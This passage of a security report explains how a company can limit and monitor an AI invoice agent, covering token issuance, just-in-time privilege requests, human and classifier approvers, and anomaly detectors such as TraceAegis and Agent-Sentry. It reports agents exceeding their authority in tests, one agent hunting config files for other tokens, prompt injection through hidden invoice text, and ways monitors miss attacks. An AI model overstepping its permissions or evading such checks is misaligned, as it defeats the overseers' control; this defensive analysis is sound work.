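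Conditional Access normally evaluates access when Entra ID issues or refreshes a token. Some Microsoft services also react within minutes to pushed security events. *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* (Graslie) lists these events, and a device's loss of compliance is not among them. A Cloud PC that becomes non-compliant would therefore probably keep its access until its token expires.

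The calculation also assumes that the issuer rejects a status that is too old. According to Prelude Security's *Understanding the Default Device Compliance Policy in Intune*, Intune by default marks a device non-compliant after 30 days without a report. An attacker who blocked only the reporting traffic might therefore keep the last good status for weeks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn of a similar danger in agents that check permissions once at start-up, since an attacker can exploit the old "allow" decision. The issuer should check when the device last reported as well as whether it is marked compliant.

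### When the status service is unreachable

If the issuer can't get a host's status, it has to either refuse the credential (failing closed) or issue it without the evidence (failing open). The right choice depends partly on whether one host or every host has stopped reporting. If the invoice agent's host stops reporting while two hundred others continue, the fault is probably on that host, and an attacker may have caused it. If every host stops at once, the management service has probably failed.

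In Intune, if a company uses two protection apps on the same platform, a device that fails to submit a scan from either one becomes non-compliant. However, if the vendor's connector is unresponsive for longer than a set number of days, Intune ignores the compliance state it supplies. This stops a vendor outage from locking out a whole company, but also lets devices through without that check. Microsoft's *Support tip* (2026) explains that users see a separate message when Intune has received no signal from the protection app, so support staff can tell a missing report from a detected threat.

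Refusing the invoice agent a new token mainly causes delay. If the agent handles 40 invoices an hour, the status service is down for three hours, and the last token covers the first 15 minutes, about 110 invoices will be left waiting. Staff could process the urgent ones by hand. The company might miss a few early-payment discounts, but most invoices are not due that day.

Allowing the request does no harm if the host is healthy. If it isn't, an attacker could read the mailbox and every supplier record, or put false matches in the queue for staff to approve. If the agent has permission to change bank details, the attacker could redirect a payment that the company may never recover. The attacker may also have caused the outage.

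The six agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, where an agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person, but they also want agents to keep working in part when something breaks. The company could do both. During a general outage, the issuer could accept a status up to 60 minutes old for the four everyday permissions but refuse every change to a supplier's record. With 15-minute tokens, the last use would again rely on evidence up to 75 minutes old, which is probably acceptable for matching invoices. If only the agent's own host stops reporting, the issuer should refuse all of the agent's requests.

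Administrators also need a way in when the checks are broken. Microsoft recommends excluding emergency accounts from Conditional Access policies so that a mistake can't lock everyone out. A company should reserve these accounts for people and never give one to an agent to keep it running.

### What a healthy sensor doesn't show

A healthy status means the company is monitoring the host and the sensor has found nothing serious. This helps against an attack that does something unusual on the machine. For example, if hidden text in an invoice makes the agent download and run a program, the sensor can detect and block the new process.

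The hidden text might instead tell the agent to match a false invoice to a real purchase order. The agent would then send a request to the accounts system through its usual interface. The sensor would record an encrypted connection to an approved address, much like several hundred others that day.

The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Every machine involved could have a healthy sensor, and a sensor that detected the deletion might classify it as routine maintenance.

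Some of an agent's work also happens on machines that the company doesn't monitor. If the invoice agent sends data to an outside currency-conversion tool, the tool's operator could copy that data, and the copying would cause no activity on the company's host.

More frequent checks of the host would not solve these problems. MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication, notes that continuous verification in zero trust systems rechecks signals such as location and device posture, but not what an agent does with access it already has. The accounts system is more likely to catch the false match because it holds the purchase orders and can compare the amounts.

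## Requests for additional privileges and the reasons given for them

An agent running from an approved image on a healthy host can still misuse its access, so the company also has to limit that access. The company can give the invoice agent only the four everyday permissions and make it request any others when a task requires them. Security engineers call this just-in-time access because the agent receives a permission when it needs it and loses it soon afterwards.

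### Starting with few permissions

Companies have usually given people permissions by role, such as accounts clerk, because nobody had time to set up new permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out which permissions the task needs and issue only those. Even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential that the issuer never created.

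Operating systems have long let users gain additional privileges temporarily. On Unix, for example, the sudo command lets an ordinary user run one command with an administrator's powers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws a parallel between sudo and AI agents' requests for additional privileges. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed.

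Many agents have more access than their tasks require. *SkillScope* (2026) covers 68,312 skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, and identifies 6,590 (about 10%) as over-privileged. When the researchers constrained what the skills could do during a task, excessive actions fell by 88.56%, and the skills could still complete legitimate tasks.

The minimum access a company can grant an agent depends on how finely it divides permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what exact values the agent passes to it, and how much data the tool returns. Permission to "read supplier records" lets an invoice agent read every supplier's record when it needs only the record of the supplier on the current invoice, even though the permission looks narrow in a list of tools.

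Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a scheme in which an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can acquire more within an envelope its owner sets. Extra authority is leased at a cost that the agent's planner can see when it chooses between two ways of doing a task. The agent returns to the baseline when the lease ends or it has spent its budget. The invoice agent's envelope might include changing an existing supplier's record but not creating a new supplier. If the agent keeps needing the same extra permission, its owner can add it to the baseline, although permissions added this way can accumulate over months.

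### A request to change one record

Suppose a supplier writes to say that it has changed banks, and an employee opens a ticket to update its details. The agent's everyday token doesn't cover this update, so the agent must ask the credential issuer for permission. Two extensions of OAuth provide most of what this request needs.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define how a program presents one token and asks for another. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), add a structured description of the access. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "suppliers.write", which can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. The agent's request could combine the two as follows:

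| Part of the request | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | `subject_token` (RFC 8693) | The agent's current token |
| Where the new token will work | `audience` (RFC 8693) | Accounts system |
| Kind of access | `type` (RFC 9396) | Supplier record change |
| Resource | `identifier` (RFC 9396) | Supplier 4471 |
| Action | `actions` (RFC 9396) | Update |
| Data | `datatypes` (RFC 9396) | Bank details |
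| New value | Company's own field | The new account number |
| Duration | Company's own field | 10 minutes |
| Reason | Company's own field | Supplier has changed banks |
| Evidence | Company's own field | Ticket 20618 |

Neither standard has a field for a reason or a requested duration. The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues lets interface designers add their own fields, but the issuer must reject any field it doesn't recognise. The company therefore has to define the "supplier record change" type before the agent can use it.

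The agent also has to describe each need separately. If one description lists "read" and "update" as actions and "address" and "bank details" as data, the request covers both actions on both kinds of data. An agent that only needs to read the bank details and update the address must send two descriptions, or it could receive permission to change the bank details too.

If the agent acts for a particular person, the request can include that person's token as the subject and the agent's own token as the actor. The new token can then name both. The IETF draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) notes that systems currently represent this relationship inconsistently.

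If the issuer approves the request, it returns a new token with its lifetime in seconds and the access granted, which may be less than the agent requested. The accounts system reads these details and accepts one kind of update to supplier 4471. Because the token also contains the new account number, the agent can't enter a different one. The agent's everyday token doesn't change, so the agent can keep using it to match invoices and has only its usual four permissions once the new token expires.

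If the issuer refuses, it returns an error code, such as `invalid_authorization_details` when the company's policy doesn't allow the access. The agent may not be able to tell from the code alone what to change. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way to report that a request wasn't detailed enough and how to correct it. The agent can also leave the change for staff and move on to the next invoice.

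### Three possible approvers

The issuer can decide by a fixed rule, ask a person, or consult a second model:

| Approver | What it checks | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Whether the fields meet written conditions | Almost immediate | Mishandles cases that its writers did not foresee |
| Person | Whether the request makes sense, with outside enquiries if needed | Seconds to days | Approves out of habit |
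| Second model | Whether the action fits the user's instructions | Usually seconds | Treats a related instruction as consent |

A rule for the invoice agent might require an open ticket that names the same supplier and a duration of ten minutes or less. The rule always produces the same result for the same request, and text hidden in an invoice can't create an exception.

Software can also help choose the smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes one such system, MiniScope, which first works out which OAuth scopes include others. It then gives each permission a weight and finds the suitable set with the lowest total weight by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. The MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether only one set has the lowest total. For example, permission to read every supplier's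 address and permission to read one supplier's entire record might have the same weight, and the company would still have to decide which it would rather grant.

Users can also write permission rules that are too broad. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users write rules for commands that it may run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of these rules effectively allowed any command.

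### How carefully people check

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August figures. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

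Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment, but the gap is still large. A tired reviewer adds very little to a reasonably good automatic check. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 76.6% of software practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Some interviewees judged a request by whether it made sense for the task. This is a reasonable test, but an attacker can pass it by making the request look like part of the task.

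People seem to object more when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have wanted a different plan, but they were at least reading what it proposed. For the invoice agent, the company should therefore reserve human approval for rare and consequential requests. An employee who sees three bank changes a month has time to call each supplier. If the same person also had to approve every purchase order the agent reads, the bank changes would probably get less attention.

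### A second model as approver

Anthropic made this automatic check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project. A second model, the classifier, examines the rest. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, which is designed to be cautious. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

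Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones. The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The dangerous ones included 52 real cases where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
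|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is about nine of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the classifier's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a steady improvement on real work.

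In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier could treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. An approver for the invoice agent could make the same mistake by treating "process today's invoices" as permission to update any bank details they contain.

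The invoice agent is also harder to judge because it runs unattended. Anthropic's classifier relies on the user's messages to infer what the user wants. When Anthropic showed it only the agent's actions, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The invoice agent may handle hundreds of invoices under one standing instruction, so its approver would need other evidence of what is wanted, such as staff tickets.

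The extra model call takes time and money, though Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the effect as small. After a wrongful refusal, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is available.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to repeated permission prompts: AI guardrails, which rely on a model's judgement and which users couldn't always control.

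NIST's principle of deterministic access decisions is a reason not to let a second model grant permissions. The company could still let the model refuse requests or send them to a person. For a bank change, the issuer would apply the fixed rule, then consult the model, then wait for a staff member. The model could delay access but could not grant it by itself. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

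### What a written reason is worth

A reason helps the approver only if it includes something they can check. Suppose a criminal sends an email in a supplier's name with a new account number. The agent believes the email and requests permission because "the supplier has confirmed its new bank details in writing". This matches the email, but the email is fraudulent. The approver may find the reason clear and sensible and still not know where the money will go.

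Persuasive explanations can also make the approver's decisions worse. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before the classifier sees a session, so that the agent can't argue for an action. It also removes tool outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on the set of overeager actions. This evidence comes from one small test set, but it supports giving the approver specific facts instead of an argument.

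For the invoice agent, the approver could check each claim against a source that neither the agent nor the sender of the email controls:

| Claim in the reason | Independent check | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff asked for the change | The ticket and the name of whoever opened it | The agent can open or edit tickets |
| The supplier has changed banks | A call to the telephone number already on file | The caller uses a number from the email |
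| The change concerns this supplier | The supplier's record and recent purchase orders | The agent can edit those records |
| The change is part of the agent's job | The purpose that the company registered for the agent | The purpose is too vague to exclude anything |

Mukhija and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Human Identity*, recommend the last of these checks. They describe an agent registered to resolve billing disputes that starts exporting customer records, apparently for market analysis. The export is within its permissions but outside its registered purpose. They also explain that timing matters because a purchasing agent might receive a valid approval at 9:00 for a project the company may have cancelled by 11:30. The approval would still work unless it had expired or the issuer had checked again.

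Another defence is to set the agent's limits before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts what a task will need and sets a ceiling on the agent's authority before the agent can see the project's files or the output of its tools. Later text can influence how the agent uses its authority but can't raise the ceiling. With the same approach, the invoice agent could change only records for which staff had opened tickets before its run began. A new request in that morning's email would have to wait until a person had opened a ticket, which is a useful delay for changes to bank details.

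An agent that gives its reason as free text can also pass a hidden instruction from an invoice to a second model. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer to handle the contents of a request safely to prevent injection attacks. The company can make safe handling easier by offering a short list of reasons, such as "bank change" and "address change", and asking for a ticket number. It can keep the agent's longer explanation in a log, where investigators can later compare it with what happened.

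### Agents that don't ask

Requests are only useful if the agent makes them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents stay within their limits when nobody is attacking them. They built 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance and IT. Each task was meant to have a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one, an agent has to summarise a financial report for the marketing team, and a reference to an upcoming board meeting tempts it to read confidential minutes as well. The tools for the shortcut work if the agent calls them, so only the model's judgement stops the agent from using them.

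The researchers tested 13 models and analysed 25,207 runs. Each model broke its limits in between 3% and 61% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of its runs but broke a limit in 57.1%, and it completed the task without a violation in only 39.9%. The model with the lowest violation rate completed only 27% of its runs, so it may have stayed within its limits mainly because it did so little. All six models that completed more than 90% of their runs had violation rates of at least 43%.

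The violations were usually avoidable, since on 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without a violation. Requiring one model to write a plan first reduced its violation rate from 61% to 8%, but the share of its violation-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

Cao and colleagues also took 600 runs with violations from three models and asked three other language models to judge the first violation in each. By majority vote, the judges found that 97.4% of these violations advanced the task. The evidence for this figure is weak because no person checked the judges' answers and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.045, where 1 means perfect agreement. The judges gave almost every case the same label, so they could agree often without being able to identify the exceptions.

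The study is evidence that capable models can overreach without an attacker, but its violation rates don't predict how often they do so in ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the models, and automatically accepted a task only if two test models broke its limits in at least two of eight runs. A person who audited 20 tasks judged the permitted route to be sound in 14.

A company therefore shouldn't give an agent a permission and rely on the agent to ask before using it. The enforcement point has to block the action until the issuer grants a token, and the host must not contain other usable credentials. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission.

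The study also suggests that "this would help with the task" is a poor reason to approve a request, since most violations may also help with the task. The approver should ask whether the agent can finish the task without the permission and whether anyone authorised the action.

Even a strict request process would miss the most common violation in the study, which was collecting more data than the task required, often early in the run. The invoice agent can already read every supplier's record, so it could read fifty of them to process one invoice without asking. The company could limit each token to the suppliers in the current batch, or monitor how many records the agent reads.

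### Earning wider permissions

A company may not want to approve the same kinds of request forever. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) proposes that an agent earn more autonomy through its record. The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry body, and its framework has four levels named after jobs:

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum before promotion |
|---|---|---|
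| Intern | Read data and report | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, each of which a person must approve | 4 weeks, with over 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Take approved kinds of action and notify people afterwards | 8 weeks without a critical incident |
| Principal | Act alone within its area and request temporary extra privileges | No further level |

The agent must also pass security checks, show business value and receive approval from its owners. An agent could reach the highest level in 14 weeks, but a significant incident at that level leads to automatic demotion. The alliance describes a healthcare IT team that promoted an agent from Intern to Junior and approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The example covers only one team and has no comparison group.

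Almost any agent could meet the acceptance threshold if reviewers approve 97% of requests largely out of habit, as Claude Code's users may have done. A better test would include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of them the reviewers caught.

A clean record is also strongest as evidence about the kinds of action the agent has already taken. If the invoice agent processes 40 invoices an hour, it will handle 12,800 in eight 40-hour weeks. If careful checks find no serious errors, the company can be reasonably confident that its rate of serious errors on similar invoices is below about one in 4,000. In that time, the agent might propose three changes to bank details. An agent that got half of such changes wrong would still get all three right one time in eight. As an Intern, the agent couldn't change bank details, so its record at that level couldn't include such a mistake.

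Wider permissions also make the agent more useful to an attacker, who may have ignored it when it had read-only access. The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. If a company lists changing supplier records as an approved action, a Senior agent could therefore change them without prior approval before anyone has tested how it responds to a forged invoice.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, partly on the basis of a reputation score. For high-stakes tasks, agents would receive access only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. The invoice agent could then match invoices with fewer spot checks, since its record contains thousands of relevant examples, but it would still need separate approval for every change to bank details. If the provider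 replaced the language model, the company would have to treat the earlier record with caution, because it would reflect a different model's behaviour.

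## How a baseline of normal agent behaviour is built

A detector can also learn a behavioural baseline from an agent's record and flag new actions that differ too much from it. This can catch misuse of permissions the agent already holds. For example, if the invoice agent normally reads one supplier's record per invoice, the detector can flag a run that reads fifty.

### From audit records to agents

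Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally. Her model builds a profile of each user's activity from the computer's audit records and flags activity that departs from it. She suggested several statistical tests, including one that compares a new value with the mean and standard deviation of past values and one that considers how likely one event is to follow another.

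In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built baselines of normal program behaviour from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system for services such as opening a file. They recorded short sequences of these calls during normal use and found that attacks on programs such as the mail server sendmail produced sequences not in the record. The method suits conventional programs because they tend to repeat the same short sequences.

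Security vendors later sold similar methods as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which compares employees, servers and devices with their own history and with others like them. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) proposes an equivalent for AI agents and estimates that they produce ten to a thousand times as many events as human users. A detector can therefore learn an agent's common actions quickly, although even a large log may contain few examples of its rare ones.

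### Events and features

The company first needs a log in which every entry identifies the agent responsible. If several agents share an API key, their actions end up in one record, and the baseline describes none of them well. The log should also come from somewhere the agent can't edit, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Each entry needs at least the time, the tool, the values the agent passed to it and the result. Sharif adds a signature, a sequence number and a hash of the previous entry, so that deleted or altered entries can be detected.

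The detector then turns these entries into features, which are properties that it can count or compare:

| Feature | Normal for the invoice agent | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mostly reading and matching | A run of supplier updates |
| Order of calls | Reads an invoice, then matches it | Updates a supplier straight after reading an invoice |
| Data touched | One supplier's record per invoice | Fifty records for one invoice |
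| Volume | About 40 invoices an hour | Several hundred record reads an hour |
| Time | Weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00 | Activity at 3:00 on a Sunday |
| Destinations | Accounts system and model provider | An address it has never contacted |

Some features summarise a whole distribution. Sharif's baseline includes how concentrated an agent's payments are. The Herfindahl index can measure this by adding the squares of each recipient's share. If ten suppliers each receive a tenth of the payments, the index is 0.10. It rises to about 0.33 if one supplier receives 55% and the other nine receive 5% each, even though the ten suppliers are the same.

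Attackers can influence some features more easily than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses features such as the number of calls in a session, the share of calls that write data, and the length of the text that tools return. An attacker who plants instructions in a tool's output could keep that output to an ordinary length. The share of calls that write data is harder to control, because it depends on what the agent does after reading the instructions.

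### The learning period

The learning period, the stretch of past activity from which the detector learns, has to be long enough to include rare legitimate actions. Suppose the invoice agent updates a supplier's record three times a month on average, at random times. A one-week learning period has about a 50% chance of containing no updates, while a 90-day period will almost certainly contain some. If the agent makes only two updates a year, even a 90-day period has about a 61% chance of containing none.

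Sharif recommends keeping both a 24-hour and a 90-day baseline and comparing each new event with both. The 24-hour baseline reflects recent changes, and the 90-day one gives a reference point if the agent's behaviour shifts gradually.

The learning period also has to be free of attacks, or the detector will treat them as normal. The company could check supplier updates from that period against staff tickets before using the data. It could also limit the agent to read access during the period, but then the baseline would contain no examples of legitimate updates.

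### Scoring a quantity

For a quantity such as the number of supplier records read in an hour, the detector can calculate

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation,

where x is the new value and the mean and standard deviation come from the learning period. Suppose the invoice agent reads 40 records an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An hour with 55 reads gives z = 3, and an hour with 400 gives z = 72.

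The company then has to choose a threshold. If the hourly totals followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), a threshold of 3 would flag about one normal hour in 740, or one every 93 eight-hour days. Real workloads are usually more uneven, for example because many invoices arrive at the end of the month. It's safer to test thresholds on normal activity that the detector did not learn from and choose one that flags no more than, say, 0.5% of it.

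### Scoring a sequence

For the order of calls, the detector can measure the surprise of each step:

surprise = −log₂ P(next tool | last tool).

P is the probability of the next tool given the previous one. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 cases in which the invoice agent read an invoice and then made another call. It matched an order 900 times, flagged the invoice for staff 98 times and updated a supplier twice. The agent has five tools, and it never used the other two at this point. Dividing each count by 1,000 would give those two tools a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding 1 to each of the five counts, which brings the total to 1,005:

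| Next tool after "read invoice" | Times seen | Smoothed probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match order | 900 | 901/1,005 | 0.16 bits |
| Flag | 98 | 99/1,005 | 3.3 bits |
| Update supplier | 2 | 3/1,005 | 8.4 bits |
| Read supplier | 0 | 1/1,005 | 10.0 bits |
| Read invoice | 0 | 1/1,005 | 10.0 bits |

A legitimate supplier update is therefore almost as surprising as a call the agent has never made at this point. The 1.6-bit difference depends on only two past updates. A threshold of 9 bits would separate the two cases, but if the learning period had contained no updates, the next legitimate one would also score 10.0 bits.

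The score measures how rare an action is, not how harmful. If hidden text in an email makes the agent match a false invoice to a real purchase order, the call scores only 0.16 bits, whereas reading two invoices in a row is harmless but gives the second call a score of 10.0 bits.

The detector can also score a whole run, but averaging the step scores can hide a single strange call. In this example, a normal step after reading an invoice scores 0.49 bits on average. Over 100 invoices, one call to an unseen tool raises the average to about 0.58, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. Using the highest score instead would catch that call, but it would also flag every run with a legitimate supplier update.

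The detector in this example looks back only one step. If it looked back two steps, it would have 25 possible histories to learn from instead of five, with fewer observations of each.

### Whose behaviour counts as normal

An individual baseline compares an agent with its own past. It reflects the agent's particular habits, but it needs enough history, and gradual changes can become part of the baseline.

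A peer-group baseline compares an agent with others that do the same job. If one of twenty invoice agents starts reading far more supplier records than the rest, it stands out even if its own baseline has shifted. The comparison is weaker when all twenty run the same image and model, because a shared fault would look normal. An attacker might also try to place an agent in a group with a more permissive baseline. Sharif therefore requires a recognised authority to sign the group's membership list, which must state a purpose and an expiry date.

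A task-specific baseline measures each kind of work separately. Suppose the invoice agent spends 5% of its hours checking for duplicate suppliers, when it reads about 400 records an hour, and the rest on ordinary matching, when it reads about 40. A single baseline for all its work would have a mean of 58 records an hour and a standard deviation of about 79. If an attacker made the agent read 250 records during an hour of matching, z would be only 2.4 against this baseline, but 42 against a baseline for matching alone. The detector should get the name of the task from the company's scheduler, because a compromised agent could claim to be checking for duplicates.

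A new agent has no history of its own. A company can start with one or more of the following:

- It can use the baseline of a peer group until the agent has enough history.
- If the agent has already worked elsewhere, it can import that baseline. Sharif's proposal requires a signature and a validity period on any baseline that organisations exchange.
- It can run the agent on old invoices in a test environment and learn from the results.
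- It can limit the agent to a short list of permitted actions and have staff review the rest.

The same problem returns when the provider replaces the language model.

### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns only from normal runs. It uses a gateway's log of tool calls, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The researchers tested it on one agent that recommends hospital departments to patients and another that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

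The detector first works out which tools normally come before others. In a normal run, the clinic agent looks up valid symptom keywords, gets a recommendation and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. The order of the departments can vary, so the detector treats them as alternatives at the same level and splits the run into shorter units. For example, the run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort is split into one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.

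A language model then writes a rule for each unit and merges similar rules. If past patients with knee pain went to orthopaedics, and so did those with arm pain, the merged rule lists both symptoms.

The detector first checks whether each unit in a new run has appeared before. If they all have, a language model compares the run's details with the rules. Referring a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check but fail the second. The second check might also catch the invoice agent matching one supplier's invoice to another supplier's purchase order.

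The researchers collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had an unseen sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with the wrong details. They also gave the same runs to language models without the learned rules:

| Agent | Language model | Detected by model alone | Detected by TraceAegis | Implied false alarm rate of TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
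| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 8% |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 76.0% | 93.3% | 36% |
| Procurement | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 7% |
| Procurement | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, so the last column is an estimate based on their precision (the share of flagged runs that were abnormal), detection rate and accuracy. Together, these figures imply about 300 normal runs in each test. They also don't state which normal runs they used for training and which for testing. If the two sets overlapped, the false alarm rates on new runs could be higher.

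Without splitting runs into units, TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B detected only 57.7% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs, and most of its alarms were false. For the procurement agent, wrong details were harder to detect than wrong sequences. With either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught all 150 abnormal runs with unseen sequences but missed 20 of the 150 that had familiar sequences and wrong details.

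The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. Internal testers created 140 abnormal sequences, for instance by making the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 (94%). The researchers gave no false alarm rate for this test either, so it provides little evidence of how many alerts the company would have to investigate in ordinary use.

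### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) uses a different signal, the source of each value in a tool call. An account number might come from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the company's contact list, or from an email that anyone could have sent. An attacker can word a prompt injection in many ways, but the attacker's account number usually still has to come from an untrusted source.

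Agent-Sentry checks each action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier calculates the probability that the action is malicious. It uses 17 features, including the number of earlier calls, the share of values from untrusted sources and whether each value appears in the user's request. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or more.
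2. For actions in between, it compares values such as account numbers and email addresses with a list from earlier normal runs, and checks their sources. It allows the action if it can verify the values.
3. A language model judges the remaining actions. It sees the user's request, the proposed action and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

Agent-Sentry tests two versions of its first stage. One uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and the other searches for combinations of simple rules that separate normal actions from attacks. Both learn from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so Agent-Sentry isn't purely a baseline of normal behaviour. The labelled attacks probably help it detect similar attacks, but may help less with new kinds.

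For the main test, a language model generated 757 tasks for seven agents, including ones for banking, travel and shopping, and the researchers added 3,734 paraphrases. This produced 3,299 normal runs and 2,081 successful attacks. Five times, they trained Agent-Sentry on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping all paraphrases of a task in the same part. On average across the agents, the XGBoost version blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of normal runs, while the rule version blocked 95.3% and wrongly stopped 10.7%. The XGBoost version's false alarm rate ranged from 0.6% for the office agent to 8.2% for the GitHub agent, which often has legitimate reasons to use text that strangers wrote.

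The detector did much worse on tasks from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. When the researchers trained it only on tasks they had invented, false alarms rose to 35.6% for XGBoost and 20.9% for the rules. In many of the benchmark tasks, the user gives a general instruction, such as "pay this bill", and the agent takes the account number and amount from a file. The invented tasks usually included at least one important detail in the request, so the detector had learned to flag requests without one.

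A company could run into this problem if it builds a new agent's history from artificial tasks. The invoice agent also works under a general instruction and takes almost every detail from emails, so a baseline built from more specific requests would probably flag much of its ordinary work.

By itself, the language model in the third stage blocked 95.4% of attacks in the main test and wrongly stopped 2.0% of normal runs when it had a carefully tuned prompt. With a simpler prompt, it blocked 75.5% and wrongly stopped 18%. The earlier stages made the system less dependent on the prompt's wording, and in the XGBoost version they left only 3.1% of actions for the language model to judge.

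Agent-Sentry has two weaknesses that matter for invoices. First, it relies partly on the agent's own report of where each value came from, although it checks some of these claims against the source text. Second, its language model looks for passages that give the agent orders, so it can't reliably block a realistic fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number, as Sequeira and colleagues concede. Someone would still need to phone the supplier to confirm the account number.

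Abbasi and colleagues report that attacks made up about half of the test runs for TraceAegis and 39% in Agent-Sentry's main test. They also show that results can look much worse when attacks are rare or the tools are new.

### Microsoft's detections and the AEBA draft

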